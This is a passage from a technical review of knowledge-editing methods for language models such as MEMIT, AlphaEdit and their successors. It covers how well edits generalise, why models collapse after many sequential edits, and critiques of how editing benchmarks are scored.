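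Their main experiment made 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from each of three sets of facts. The edited model answered in free-form text, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Some prompts contained only the question, while others put it in a short question-and-answer template. The last column gives the edited model's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The unedited model scored 73.5%.

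| Facts | Editor | Correct with template | Correct on question alone | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 76.0% |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4% | 38.4% | 76.5% |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 50.5% | 37.5% |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0% | 28.4% | 74.0% |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9% | 73.9% | 58.0% |

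CrispEdit preserved the model's mathematical ability much better than AlphaEdit did, and took three to seven minutes per run instead of six to eight hours. AlphaEdit's losses on GSM8K are too large to be explained by noise, but CrispEdit's small gains over the original model are within the noise because the scores come from only 200 problems.

CrispEdit's advantage on the edited facts is less consistent. It won on all three sets with the template, but AlphaEdit won on two of the three when the prompt contained only the question. Removing the template cut CrispEdit's score on WikiBigEdit from 77.0% to 28.4%, which means that many of its edits depended on the prompt's format. MEMIT answered almost nothing correctly in these tests and scored zero on GSM8K. The next section covers such collapses after many edits.

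The comparison may favour CrispEdit somewhat, because Ikram and colleagues varied their own method's settings between fact sets but took the other editors' settings from a standard software library. They report that 100 reference examples were enough to preserve general skills, which fine-tuning without the projection badly damaged.

### What the equation guarantees

If D solves DK = R exactly, the edited matrix's output for each listed key changes by the listed amount, but the model may still not produce "Honda".

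The edit is also minimal only for the chosen target value. Its squared norm is ‖r‖²/ρ, so a target value half as far from the original would reduce it to a quarter. If that closer value also produced "Honda", the first edit would not be the smallest one that corrects the answer. The gradient search stops once it finds a target value that works, and the formula computes the edit for that value alone.

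How often an edit succeeds depends on how success is measured. In *Moir*'s experiments, MEMIT wrote 2,000 facts into OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. For 96.1% of them, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Accuracy was 83.0% on a stricter measure, which checks whether each token of the new answer is the model's top choice given the correct tokens before it. On paraphrased prompts, the two figures were 83.1% and 44.3%. When a model writes freely, as in Ikram and colleagues' tests, one wrong token can also lead to others, because the model isn't given the correct ones.

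### Edits that miss the target value

Baghel and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an edit may fail to change the answer. The target value may not produce the new answer, for instance because the KL penalty kept it too close to the original, or the edited weights may not produce the target value.

They tested this by repeating both stages on the edited model. In an example with GPT-J, the new answer's probability under the target value hardly changed between rounds, while its probability in the edited model rose towards that level, so most of the failure in this example came from the edit not reaching the target value.

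Repeating an edit can improve it, but can also damage the model. Repetition helped most in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). After one round of MEMIT on 1,000 CounterFact facts, the new answer was the model's top choice for 79.0% of them, and after four rounds for 99.7%. Accuracy on paraphrases rose from 22.0% to only 35.7%, and accuracy on neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same fell from 75.0% to 68.7%. In Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), the second round lowered accuracy on the edited facts from 91.7% to 14.3% and ruined the model's predictions of ordinary text.

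The penalty explains why one round can fall short. Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, show that a penalty with λ = 1 achieves only the share

β = ρ/(1 + ρ)

of the planned change for a single fact. In the two-input example, ρ = 1.25 and β = 5/9, which is the 0.56 in the table. The same formula describes AlphaEdit, with ρ equal to ‖Pk‖² if there are no earlier edits.

If the key and the target value stayed fixed, each further round would remove the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. In the example, the shortfall would be 4/9 after one round and (4/9)⁴ ≈ 0.04 after four. The accumulated edit would approach ROME's (0.2, 0.8), and its disturbance would approach 0.8. Repeating the edit thus gradually cancels the effect of the penalty, which may be why neighbouring facts suffered in GPT-2 XL. The collapse of Llama 2 doesn't fit this account, in which every round brings the output closer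 to the target.

The achieved share differs from fact to fact. Liu and colleagues computed ρ for 500 facts from each of two test sets. The 95th percentile of ρ was 48.9 times the 5th percentile in ZsRE and four to five times in CounterFact. How much β varies also depends on the size of ρ. A 49-fold increase in ρ from 0.1 to 4.9 raises β from 0.09 to 0.83, but a 49-fold increase from 20 to 980 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.999.

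For a single fact, the planned change can be lengthened to make up the shortfall. In the example, planning a change of 1.8 instead of 1 achieves exactly 1 and gives the same edit as ROME. Liu and colleagues argue that this has limits. They assume that an edit needs an achieved change of at least m and an unachieved remainder of at most τ. If β is the fraction of the planned change that is achieved, the planned length must lie between m/β and τ/(1 − β), which is impossible when β is below m/(m + τ).

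I find the upper limit hard to justify for a single fact, because the unachieved remainder changes no weights. Their measurements do suggest some such limit when MEMIT edits many facts together. Facts with a large ρ did best with a much weaker KL penalty than facts with a small ρ, although one would expect facts with a small β to need a longer planned change, and so a weaker penalty. A possible reason is that in a batch the planned change for one fact also affects others with similar keys.

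MetaKE accounts for the penalty when choosing the target value. It simulates the closed-form edit on the last edited layer, measures how well the simulated model answers the question and preserves unrelated answers, and adjusts the target value by gradient descent. After 15 steps, AlphaEdit makes the actual edit. The table gives results after 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Model and facts | AlphaEdit: exact prompt, paraphrase | MetaKE: exact prompt, paraphrase |
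|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B), ZsRE | 93.5%, 83.7% | 98.1%, 91.3% |
| GPT-J (6B), ZsRE | 99.6%, 95.8% | 99.8%, 97.4% |
| LLaMA3 (8B), ZsRE | 94.3%, 88.4% | 96.8%, 92.5% |
| LLaMA3 (8B), CounterFact | 99.2%, 86.2% | 99.97%, 98.0% |

The gains are largest where AlphaEdit scored lowest. On LLaMA3 with CounterFact, however, a variant of AlphaEdit called BLUE had already reached 97.6% on paraphrases. Liu and colleagues also ran a version of MetaKE on LLaMA3 whose simulation left out the protected directions and earlier edits. On ZsRE, it reached 95.9% on exact prompts and 90.8% on paraphrases, more than half of the full method's gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from tuning the target value on a simulated edit, even one without these constraints.

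These scores are much higher than AlphaEdit's in Ikram and colleagues' tests, but the number of edits and the test both differ. Liu and colleagues follow AlphaEdit's original protocol. According to Ikram and colleagues, that protocol supplies the correct preceding tokens and so overstates how well the edits work.

### Rephrased questions and the covariance trap

A paraphrase such as "Which company makes the iPad?" gives a slightly different key, k + δ, so the edit changes the output by r + Dδ instead of r. An exact one-fact edit can therefore produce the target value for the listed prompt but not for a paraphrase.

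Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind MetaKE, argue in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that weighting by C makes this worse. They study edits that change several facts about the same subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. The editor reads the key at the last token of the subject, before the model has processed the words that specify the fact. Both facts therefore have the same key but need different values, so DK = R has no solution. An existing method, MEMIT-Merge, looks for one target value that makes all the new answers likely.

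Liu and colleagues measured how much random noise they could add to this value before the model's accuracy on the new answers fell below about 90%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average tolerance was 92.9 for isolated facts but 23.3 for several facts about one subject. When they rephrased the edited statements as questions or instructions, the deviation Dδ averaged 26.1 if the edit used C, which is above the 23.3 tolerance, and 17.4 if they replaced C with the identity matrix.

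Their mathematical explanation doesn't work. It assumes that KᵀC⁻¹δ is approximately zero, so that they can approximate the deviation by the length of C⁻¹δ, which can be large. But the full formula for the deviation is

R(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹δ,

so the same assumption makes the deviation itself approximately zero. The case against C therefore rests on the measurements.

A simpler argument supports part of their claim. Among all edits that give one key the required change, the one with the smallest plain norm also has the smallest worst-case deviation for a δ of given length. Weighting by C usually increases this worst case. In the two-input example, the plain edit gives both rephrased keys, (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), a change of 0.9, while the weighted edit gives the first only 0.84 but the second 0.96. If the differences between phrasings had the same statistics as ordinary keys, the mean squared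 deviation would be proportional to tr(D C Dᵀ), which the weighted edit minimizes. Whether weighting by C helps therefore depends on how rephrasing a question changes its key, and the measurements suggest that it hurts in this setting.

Even those measurements may partly reflect the size of the edit, because replacing C in a penalized edit also changes how much of the planned change it achieves. With λ = 1, replacing C raises the achieved change in the two-input example from 0.56 to 0.67. In a real layer, the achieved change could rise or fall, and a smaller edit would deviate less whatever its direction. The argument also doesn't extend to isolated facts, for which a deviation of 26.1 would be far below the tolerance of 92.9.

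Liu and colleagues' editor, RoSE, uses the identity matrix and computes the target value from several phrasings of each fact. RoSE did better than MEMIT-Merge on both models when they asked about the edited facts in the form of instructions.

| Model | Measure | MEMIT-Merge | RoSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Efficacy | 75.5% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Paraphrases | 52.8% | 63.8% |
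| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Efficacy | 75.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Paraphrases | 58.5% | 66.9% |

Removing either component lowered both scores, so only part of the improvement comes from dropping C.

Liu and colleagues consider C unnecessary for locality as well, because keys for different subjects are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.04. Small overlaps with many old keys can still add up, but the locality scores show little harm. On Qwen, locality fell from 64.3% before editing to 63.8% with MEMIT-Merge and 63.3% with RoSE. The main results don't include mathematics or code, which suffered most in *Moir*'s experiments when C came from unsuitable text.

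## What happens when edits accumulate

A deployed model needs corrections for as long as it is in use, so an editor often has to change weights it has already edited. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed on LLaMA-3-8B after about 2,000 edits applied one at a time, although the model still worked after 10,000 edits applied as one batch. Each closed-form edit is the smallest for the weights it starts from, but a series of such edits can still add up to a large change and disrupt earlier facts.

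### Two edits to one layer

A second edit can break the first even when each is the smallest possible change. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights (0, 0), and we measure distance in L₂. The first edit must make the output 1 on the input (1, 0), and the smallest change gives the weights (1, 0). The second edit must make the output 0 on (1, 1), where it is now 1. The smallest change lowers both weights by 0.5 and gives (0.5, −0.5), but the output on (1, 0) is then 0.5 instead of the required 1.

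Only the weights (1, −1) satisfy both requirements. They are 1.41 from the original weights, while the two successive edits ended 0.71 away. The order of the edits also matters. In reverse order, the requirement on (1, 1) already holds, so the first edit changes nothing. The second edit then gives (1, 0), which outputs 1 on (1, 1) instead of the required 0.

Alternating the two edits would approach (1, −1), halving the remaining distance each round. The closer the two inputs are in direction, the more rounds this takes.

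A series of edits can also satisfy every requirement and still change the model more than necessary. Suppose the output must be at least 1 on (1, 1), and a later edit requires at least 1 on (1, 0). Starting from weights of (0, 0), making the smallest edit each time gives (0.5, 0.5) and then (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 from the starting point. Weights of (1, 0) meet both requirements at a distance of 1. The second edit leaves the second weight at 0.5, even though raising the first weight to 1 makes that increase unnecessary.

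### Three ways to keep earlier edits

An editor can require each new edit to leave the outputs for all earlier keys unchanged. In the two-edit example, the second edit can then change only the second weight, and lowering it by 1 gives (1, −1). When every requirement is an equation, this constraint always produces the smallest joint edit, because the total change remains a combination of the edited keys, as in the closed-form solution.

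If an editor forbids any change to the outputs for earlier keys, each independent key removes a direction available to later edits, so those edits become larger and eventually impossible. History-regularized editors therefore penalize such changes instead of forbidding them. They add kkᵀ to the penalty matrix for each past key k, so the matrix keeps the same dimensions however many edits there have been.

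Another remedy is to solve for all the facts again from the original weights W₀. With MEMIT's penalty, the editor needs only two running sums,

A = λC + Σ kkᵀ and B = Σ rkᵀ,

where r = v − W₀k is the change that a fact requires in the original output. The total edit is Δ = BA⁻¹. This takes a copy of the original weights and, for each edited layer of LLaMA-3-8B, the inverse of a matrix with 14,336 rows and columns.

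These sums also keep facts that later edits replaced. If one edit sets the output for a key to 1 and a later edit sets it to 0, the solution outputs 0.5 when λ is negligible. To prevent this, the editor would have to find the old entry and subtract it. History regularization has the same problem. CounterFact and ZsRE rarely reveal it because most of their edits concern different subjects. However, facts that keep changing are a main reason to edit a model.

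The remaining option is to restrict updates to directions that the reference text and earlier edits don't use. For exact constraints on a linear layer, this is the same as leaving the protected outputs unchanged. In practice, the result depends on the threshold below which a direction counts as unused. Raising the threshold leaves more room for new facts but allows each edit to disturb old outputs more.

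### How the weights grow

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, attribute the collapse to feedback between the weights and the target values. They start from the smallest L₂ edit for one fact, which replaces the output Wk with the target v and leaves W unchanged in every direction perpendicular to k. The squared norm of the weights therefore becomes

‖W‖² + (‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²)/‖k‖².

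For the second edit in the example, this is 1 + (0 − 1)/2 = 0.5, the squared length of (0.5, −0.5).

The weights grow whenever the target is longer than the output it replaces. The gradient search finds each target using the already edited model, and in Liu and colleagues' measurements, larger weights led to longer outputs and even longer targets. If both squared lengths rise in proportion to ‖W‖², and the target's rises faster, each edit multiplies ‖W‖² by roughly the same factor above 1. This makes the growth exponential, which matches the norms they recorded while MEMIT edited Llama 3 and GPT-J. The relation between weights and targets is a fit to data, so it accounts for how the growth continues but not for why targets lengthen faster than outputs.

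Their remedy, norm anchoring, rescales every target to a typical length measured on the unedited model. Under the same fitted relation, this keeps the weight norm bounded. They tested it on Llama 3 8B with one CounterFact fact per update.

| Editor | Edits before collapse | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| RECT (keeps only the largest entries of each change) | 400 | 1,400 |
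| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | no collapse in 20,877 |

Anchoring left MEMIT's efficacy unchanged and raised AlphaEdit's by one percentage point in 1,000 separate edits to the original model, so it doesn't work simply by weakening each edit.

How much anchoring helps depends on the model. Efficacy is measured by comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers, so a ruined model scores about 50%. After all 20,877 edits, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 66.3% on Llama 3 and 62.7% on GPT-J, compared with 98.0% and 98.7% for the anchored editor. On Qwen2.5-7B, anchoring raised efficacy only from 84.6% to 90.4% and lowered accuracy on paraphrases from 58.4% to 55.1%. Even with anchoring, accuracy on neighbouring facts on Llama 3 fell from 89.8% before editing to 60.4%.

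### Leakage through the null space

If AlphaEdit's projection were exact, no number of edits could change the layer's outputs on the reference text. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured the actual change, which it calls knowledge leakage, over 2,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B. The leakage grew as edits accumulated and was often larger than MEMIT's.

The projection leaks because of its threshold. The matrix C for ordinary text usually has no zero eigenvalues, so an edit D confined to directions with eigenvalues below a threshold of 0.02 can still change the outputs on that text, with a mean squared change of up to 0.02‖D‖². This limit is small for a small edit, but it grows a hundredfold if the accumulated change grows tenfold. Weight growth therefore increases leakage, so the two are not separate explanations.

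BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty on reference outputs within the projected directions. It also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits to protect earlier edits. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact with one fact per update. All three editors penalize changes to past keys. An edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top choice, so a ruined model scores zero.

| Model and editor | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
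|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-J, BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

MEMIT, which has no projection, stayed effective for more edits than AlphaEdit on Llama 3, but AlphaEdit did much better on GPT-J. Removing either of BetaEdit's additions reduced its efficacy to zero by 5,000 edits on Llama 3 but changed it by less than one point on GPT-J. The need for leakage control at that length therefore seems to depend on the model.

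Liu and colleagues also ask why remembering past edits protects the rest of the model. They prove that penalizing changes to past keys makes the accumulated change smaller, provided that no two updates have a negative inner product. The two-edit example breaks this condition because its updates are (1, 0) and (−0.5, −0.5), and protecting the first edit increases the total change from 0.71 to 1.41.

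One control experiment replaced the past keys in the history penalty with keys from randomly chosen facts. This slowed the growth of the weights but lowered efficacy, so the past keys do more than strengthen the penalty. The past keys help less when many edits share nearly the same key. This happens when the editor reads the key at the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", and the updates then interfere with each other. On Llama 3, reading the key there gave an efficacy of 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000, even with the history penalty. Reading it at the subject gave 96.8% after 300 edits and 95.6% after 2,000.

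### Which part of AlphaEdit protects the model

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, varied AlphaEdit's components separately on Llama 3 8B. When they removed the projection but kept the penalty on the size of the edit, efficacy and accuracy on paraphrases and neighbouring facts hardly changed across most penalty strengths. The projection matrix is also almost the identity, because only a few dozen of the edited layer's input directions exceed the default threshold. This is weaker evidence that the projection has little effect, since those few directions could account for most of the layer's activity on ordinary text.

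Lowering the threshold made the projection remove more directions. Accuracy on neighbouring facts improved, but efficacy and accuracy on paraphrases fell sharply. The removed directions were evidently also useful for writing the new facts.

Changing the size penalty had the largest effect. At a strength of 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude and all three scores collapsed. At 0.0001 there were large temporary spikes, and from 0.001 upwards the updates stayed bounded. Yang and colleagues conclude that regularization is the main control, but their other results narrow this claim. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by at most 1.6 points on any of three models, so the penalty's exact strength matters little once it is strong enough to keep the updates stable.

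Another of their tests also casts doubt on AlphaEdit's projection. FisherEdit replaces the projection with a penalty that weights each parameter by its Fisher information. With every weight set to one, the method applies a plain L₂ penalty and still protects past keys, but uses no information about ordinary text. This version reached 99.9% efficacy and kept 72.2% of neighbouring facts correct, compared with 99.8% and 73.3% for AlphaEdit. Using the actual Fisher values raised the share of neighbouring facts kept correct to 75.7% in that run. Across three shuffled orders of the edits, however, FisherEdit and AlphaEdit kept almost the same share correct (73.9% and 73.8%), and FisherEdit's advantage was on paraphrases.

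All these runs applied about 1,000 edits in batches of 100, or only about ten updates. They show that AlphaEdit can work without its projection for that many updates, but not whether it can for thousands. Every version also kept the penalty on past keys, so the ablations don't test whether that penalty was necessary.

### Matching the batch solution one edit at a time

Liu and colleagues show that sequential editing can reproduce the batch solution exactly. Let Δ = BA⁻¹ be the total edit so far, and write A′ = A + kkᵀ for the matrix after adding a new fact. The new total edit Δ′ must satisfy

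Δ′A′ = B + rkᵀ = Δ(A′ − kkᵀ) + rkᵀ,

and therefore

Δ′ = Δ + (r − Δk)kᵀA′⁻¹.

Since r = v − W₀k, the term r − Δk equals v − Wk, where W is the current weight matrix. This difference is the change still needed after the earlier edits.

The formula for history-regularized editing has a residual r where the batch-equivalent rule has r − Δk. But Yang and colleagues define the residual from the current weights, as v − Wk, which makes the two rules identical for the same keys and targets. Any difference in results must then come from how the program obtains the keys, targets and residuals. The batch-equivalent editor takes them from the original model, so growing weights can't lengthen its targets.

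The paper also derives upper limits on the weight norm. If keys and residuals stay bounded, the limit grows linearly with the number of edits for history-blind editing, grows logarithmically for history-regularized editing, and stays constant for the batch-equivalent rule. For example, suppose a single weight starts at 0, and the key, the penalty and every residual are 1. After 10,000 edits, the weight is 5,000 under history-blind editing, about 8.8 under history-regularized editing, and just below 1 under the batch-equivalent rule.

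In this example, the history-blind weight grows linearly only if the target rises every time the weight does, because the residual is measured from the current weight and must stay at 1. With a fixed target of 1, the weight would approach 1. Linear growth therefore requires something like the feedback that norm anchoring removes.

These limits also can't explain the early failures. Under the same assumptions, with MEMIT's usual λ of 15,000, the limits on 10,000 history-blind updates add up to less than the constant limit on the batch-equivalent editor. Yet history-blind editors typically failed within a few hundred edits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that keys and residuals can grow with the weights near collapse, in which case the assumed bounds no longer hold.

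The batch-equivalent rule worked well in practice. The table shows results for MEMIT with this rule, applied to Qwen3-8B using facts from CounterFact, with one fact per update. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the weight norm is for the first of the five edited layers.

| Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrases | MMLU | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 72.5% | 170 |
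| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 72.5% | 193 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 70.5% | 212 |

The norm was still rising after 10,000 edits, though more slowly than at first. Efficacy fell to 91.3%, as it did with ordinary batch editing.

Rounding errors can break the equivalence with batch editing. Updating both the inverse matrix and the weights from their previous values lowered efficacy after 10,000 edits to 81.2%. Recomputing the inverse each time gave 88.2%, and only rebuilding the weights from the original model matched the batch result. The reported running time of 9 hours for 10,000 edits on LLaMA-3-8B is for the fast version, which has the largest rounding errors. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a related editor took 15 to 18 hours.

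The guarantee also requires the edited layers to have independent targets, but in MEMIT's usual algorithm, an edit to one layer changes the keys in later layers. With that algorithm on Qwen3-8B, efficacy after 10,000 edits was 89.7% when each target was found on the original model, 93.8% when it was found on the edited model, and 92.1% with batch editing. Targets from an edited model therefore don't always lead to collapse, at least when the program rebuilds the weights from the original after each edit.

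### What the experiments can establish about collapse

The four papers emphasize different causes, partly because they varied different things over runs of very different lengths.

| Paper | What the experiments varied | Updates in a run | What they leave unseparated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Norm Anchors* | length of the target values | up to 20,877 | smaller weights and shorter targets |
| *BetaEdit* | past keys, leakage penalty, projection | up to 10,000 | leakage and the size of the total change |
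| *FisherEdit* | projection, threshold, size penalty | about 10 | effects that take thousands of updates to build up |
| *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* | past keys, batch-equivalent updates | 10,000 | fixed targets and the corrected residual |

FisherEdit and BetaEdit disagree less than their explanations suggest. Both found that AlphaEdit's default projection gives weak protection. FisherEdit showed this by removing the projection over ten updates, and BetaEdit by measuring what passed through it over 2,000 updates. They differ on what to add, but FisherEdit's runs are too short to show whether a size penalty would also prevent the later failures.

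The anchoring experiments give the most direct evidence of a cause because they changed only the length of the targets and kept each editor's update rule. Feedback through the targets accounts for much of AlphaEdit's collapse on Llama 3, but it can't fully explain MEMIT's failure, which still occurred at 1,500 edits with anchored targets. AlphaEdit differs from MEMIT both in its projection and in its protection of past keys. Running anchored MEMIT with and without past keys in the penalty would show how much of the remaining difference comes from protecting those keys.

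## What controlled comparisons show about behaviour outside the specification

The case for a minimal edit is that it leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. When researchers introduce an editing method, they usually test this by comparing it with a few rival methods, on models and measures they chose themselves. Studies that compare many correction methods on the same models provide a harder test, as do studies that test edited models in ways the usual benchmarks don't.

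### Sixteen methods on five image classifiers

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) ran 16 methods on five image classifiers, from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits to a 249-layer network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Six of the methods retrain or fine-tune the whole model, two change selected layers, and eight look for faulty neurons and change their weights. The study gave the methods one set of images for the repair and scored them on another. It counted how many of the original model's test errors each method corrected and how many of its correct test answers became wrong.

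| What the method changes | Relative change in accuracy | Share of test errors corrected | Test images that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Selected layers | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Selected neurons | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

These averages seem to cover only the 63 of 80 combinations in which a method ran and reduced accuracy by less than 10%. All five combinations that exceeded this limit involved whole-model methods, so the table makes those methods look better than they are. Only 11 of the 63 corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used whole-model methods.

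A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. Editable Training, which retrains a model so that later corrections are easier, corrected 36.5% of the test errors in one case and introduced new errors on about 12% of the test images. These figures are consistent with a classifier in the study that started at 65.5% accuracy. For that classifier, the corrections also amount to about 12% of the images, so accuracy barely moved even though a quarter of the answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

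The method closest to a minimal edit was 3M-DNN, which uses a verifier to search for the smallest changes to separate parts of a network. To save computation, You and colleagues let it change only one part. On the digit classifier and one of the photograph classifiers, it turned no right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy didn't change either, so it can't have corrected any test errors. But a face classifier began to misclassify 3.24% of the test images after the edit, and the gap in its error rates between racial groups rose from about 0.020 to 0.029, the largest relative increase for any method.

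The study doesn't report whether each method corrected the images it was given. An edit proven correct on every listed image could still score zero in this comparison if none of the correction carried over to other images. The comparison also omits APRNN and the decoupled method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, and REASSURE ran on only two of the five classifiers. It is therefore a good test of how fixing a model affects behaviour outside the specification, but it covers few of the provable methods.

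No method did best on every measure. HUDD, which retrains on representative failures, raised accuracy by 5% on one classifier but consistently made the models easier to fool with small perturbations. Methods that changed the model more tended to correct more errors but also introduce more. Most methods also did worse on the more complex classifiers. Apricot, which adjusts weights with the help of 20 extra models, corrected over 70% of the errors on digits but only 2.6% on a harder set of photographs. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy by more than 10%. The task and the number of classes changed along with the size of the network, so size may not explain this trend.

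### Letting the edited model write its own answer

Much of the apparent success of editing language models came from how it was tested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering sets and used six editing methods to correct the answers that a model got wrong. They made each edit to a fresh copy of the original model, so the results were not affected by the collapse that follows many edits. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average success rate was 95.6% on the usual test but 38.9% when the models answered freely.

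The new questions were not the main reason for the drop, because the same switch also lowered success on two older test sets, from about 96% to 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact. The usual test differs from ordinary use in four ways, and Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time on Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE and WISE store corrections in added modules.

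| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words, not the correct ones | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

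The size of each step depends on the order. Without the instruction, letting the model decide where to stop was enough to lower FT-M's score from 100% to 20.2%.

Many of the failures in the last row began with the right answer. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. Another said that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, as the edit required, but then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. A reader could ignore the repetition but not the second mistake. In both cases the specification covered only the answer, not what should come after it. Adding an end-of-answer marker to the target might prevent some of these failures, but the study didn't include this.

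A success rate of 38.9% is still a gain, since the models answered all these questions wrongly before editing. Yang and colleagues present their result as proof that the usual tests are flawed, and they didn't try to rank every editor. They also left out methods that put the new fact into the prompt, and those methods may do better on such questions.

### Negated and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that seeking the smallest change is itself the problem. They suspect that it leads an editing method to shortcuts, similar to the way small, meaningless changes to an image can make a classifier give any chosen label. The edited model would then connect a name with an answer without having learned the fact.

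The experiment covered nine editors on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 2,000 edits per run in batches of 100. One edit, for example, changes the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model then completes either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" or the same sentence ending in "is not". In half of the runs, the edit itself used the negated sentence. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the edited answer, "English" in this example, after MEMIT edits.

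| Facts | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

A model that had learned the fact would score low in the second and fourth columns. Liu and colleagues write that all nine editors collapse on all four sets, but the last row doesn't fit this claim. On Wiki-CounterFact, Llama 3 gave the edited answer to a negated prompt only 4% to 8% of the time, whichever editor they used.

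Their main results also lack a baseline. If the original model completed "is not" with "French", it was already ignoring the negation, and the edit only replaced one wrong completion with another.

The position of the edit may explain the result better than its size. These editors read the key at the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux", before the model has processed "is" or "is not". The edit therefore makes the same change there for both prompts, which only later parts of the network can distinguish. The same would be true of a large edit at that token. Liu and colleagues didn't compare edits of different sizes, so their experiment can't show that keeping edits minimal causes the problem.

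In a second test, the edited model judged whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B, the model gave the new answer to 93.4% of the Multi-CounterFact prompts but accepted only 37.3% of the matching statements. On MQuAKE, the figures were 69.9% and 14.9%. Since "true" was always the right response, a model could score well by accepting every statement. That may have happened after EMMET edits, when the model accepted 74.1% of the MQuAKE statements but gave the new answer to only 38.2% of the prompts.

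Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal to either critique, but some later papers have changed their tests. Ikram and colleagues scored CrispEdit on free-form answers. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses a language model to detect answers that assert the new fact, then deny it and never return to it. The older tests would count such an answer as a success if they cut it off after the new fact.

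### Well-tuned fine-tuning

Papers on editing have mostly treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline because it tends to overfit, even under the limit on parameter distance that Mitchell and colleagues mention. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weak results to how those papers implemented fine-tuning. The usual implementation trains on one fact until the model has learned it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrite earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning instead goes through the whole set repeatedly.

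Changing only this order raised FT-M's success rate on 1,000 ZsRE facts with Llama 3 8B from 75.3% to 99.7%, and its accuracy on paraphrases from 67.2% to 91.8%. The average score on five general tests rose from 28.3% to 39.3%, still far below the original model's 57.3%. Computing each step from several facts at once closed much of the remaining gap.

The paper's own method, LocFT-BF, adds a search for the best part of the model to train. For Llama 3, the search compared 160 options and chose one matrix in a late layer. The table compares LocFT-BF and AlphaEdit after 3,000 edits, with the model answering freely.

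| Facts | Editor | Edited question | Paraphrase | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.7% | 33.2% | 57.1% |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 94.3% | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| WikiBigEdit | LocFT-BF | 98.9% | 73.8% | 56.9% |
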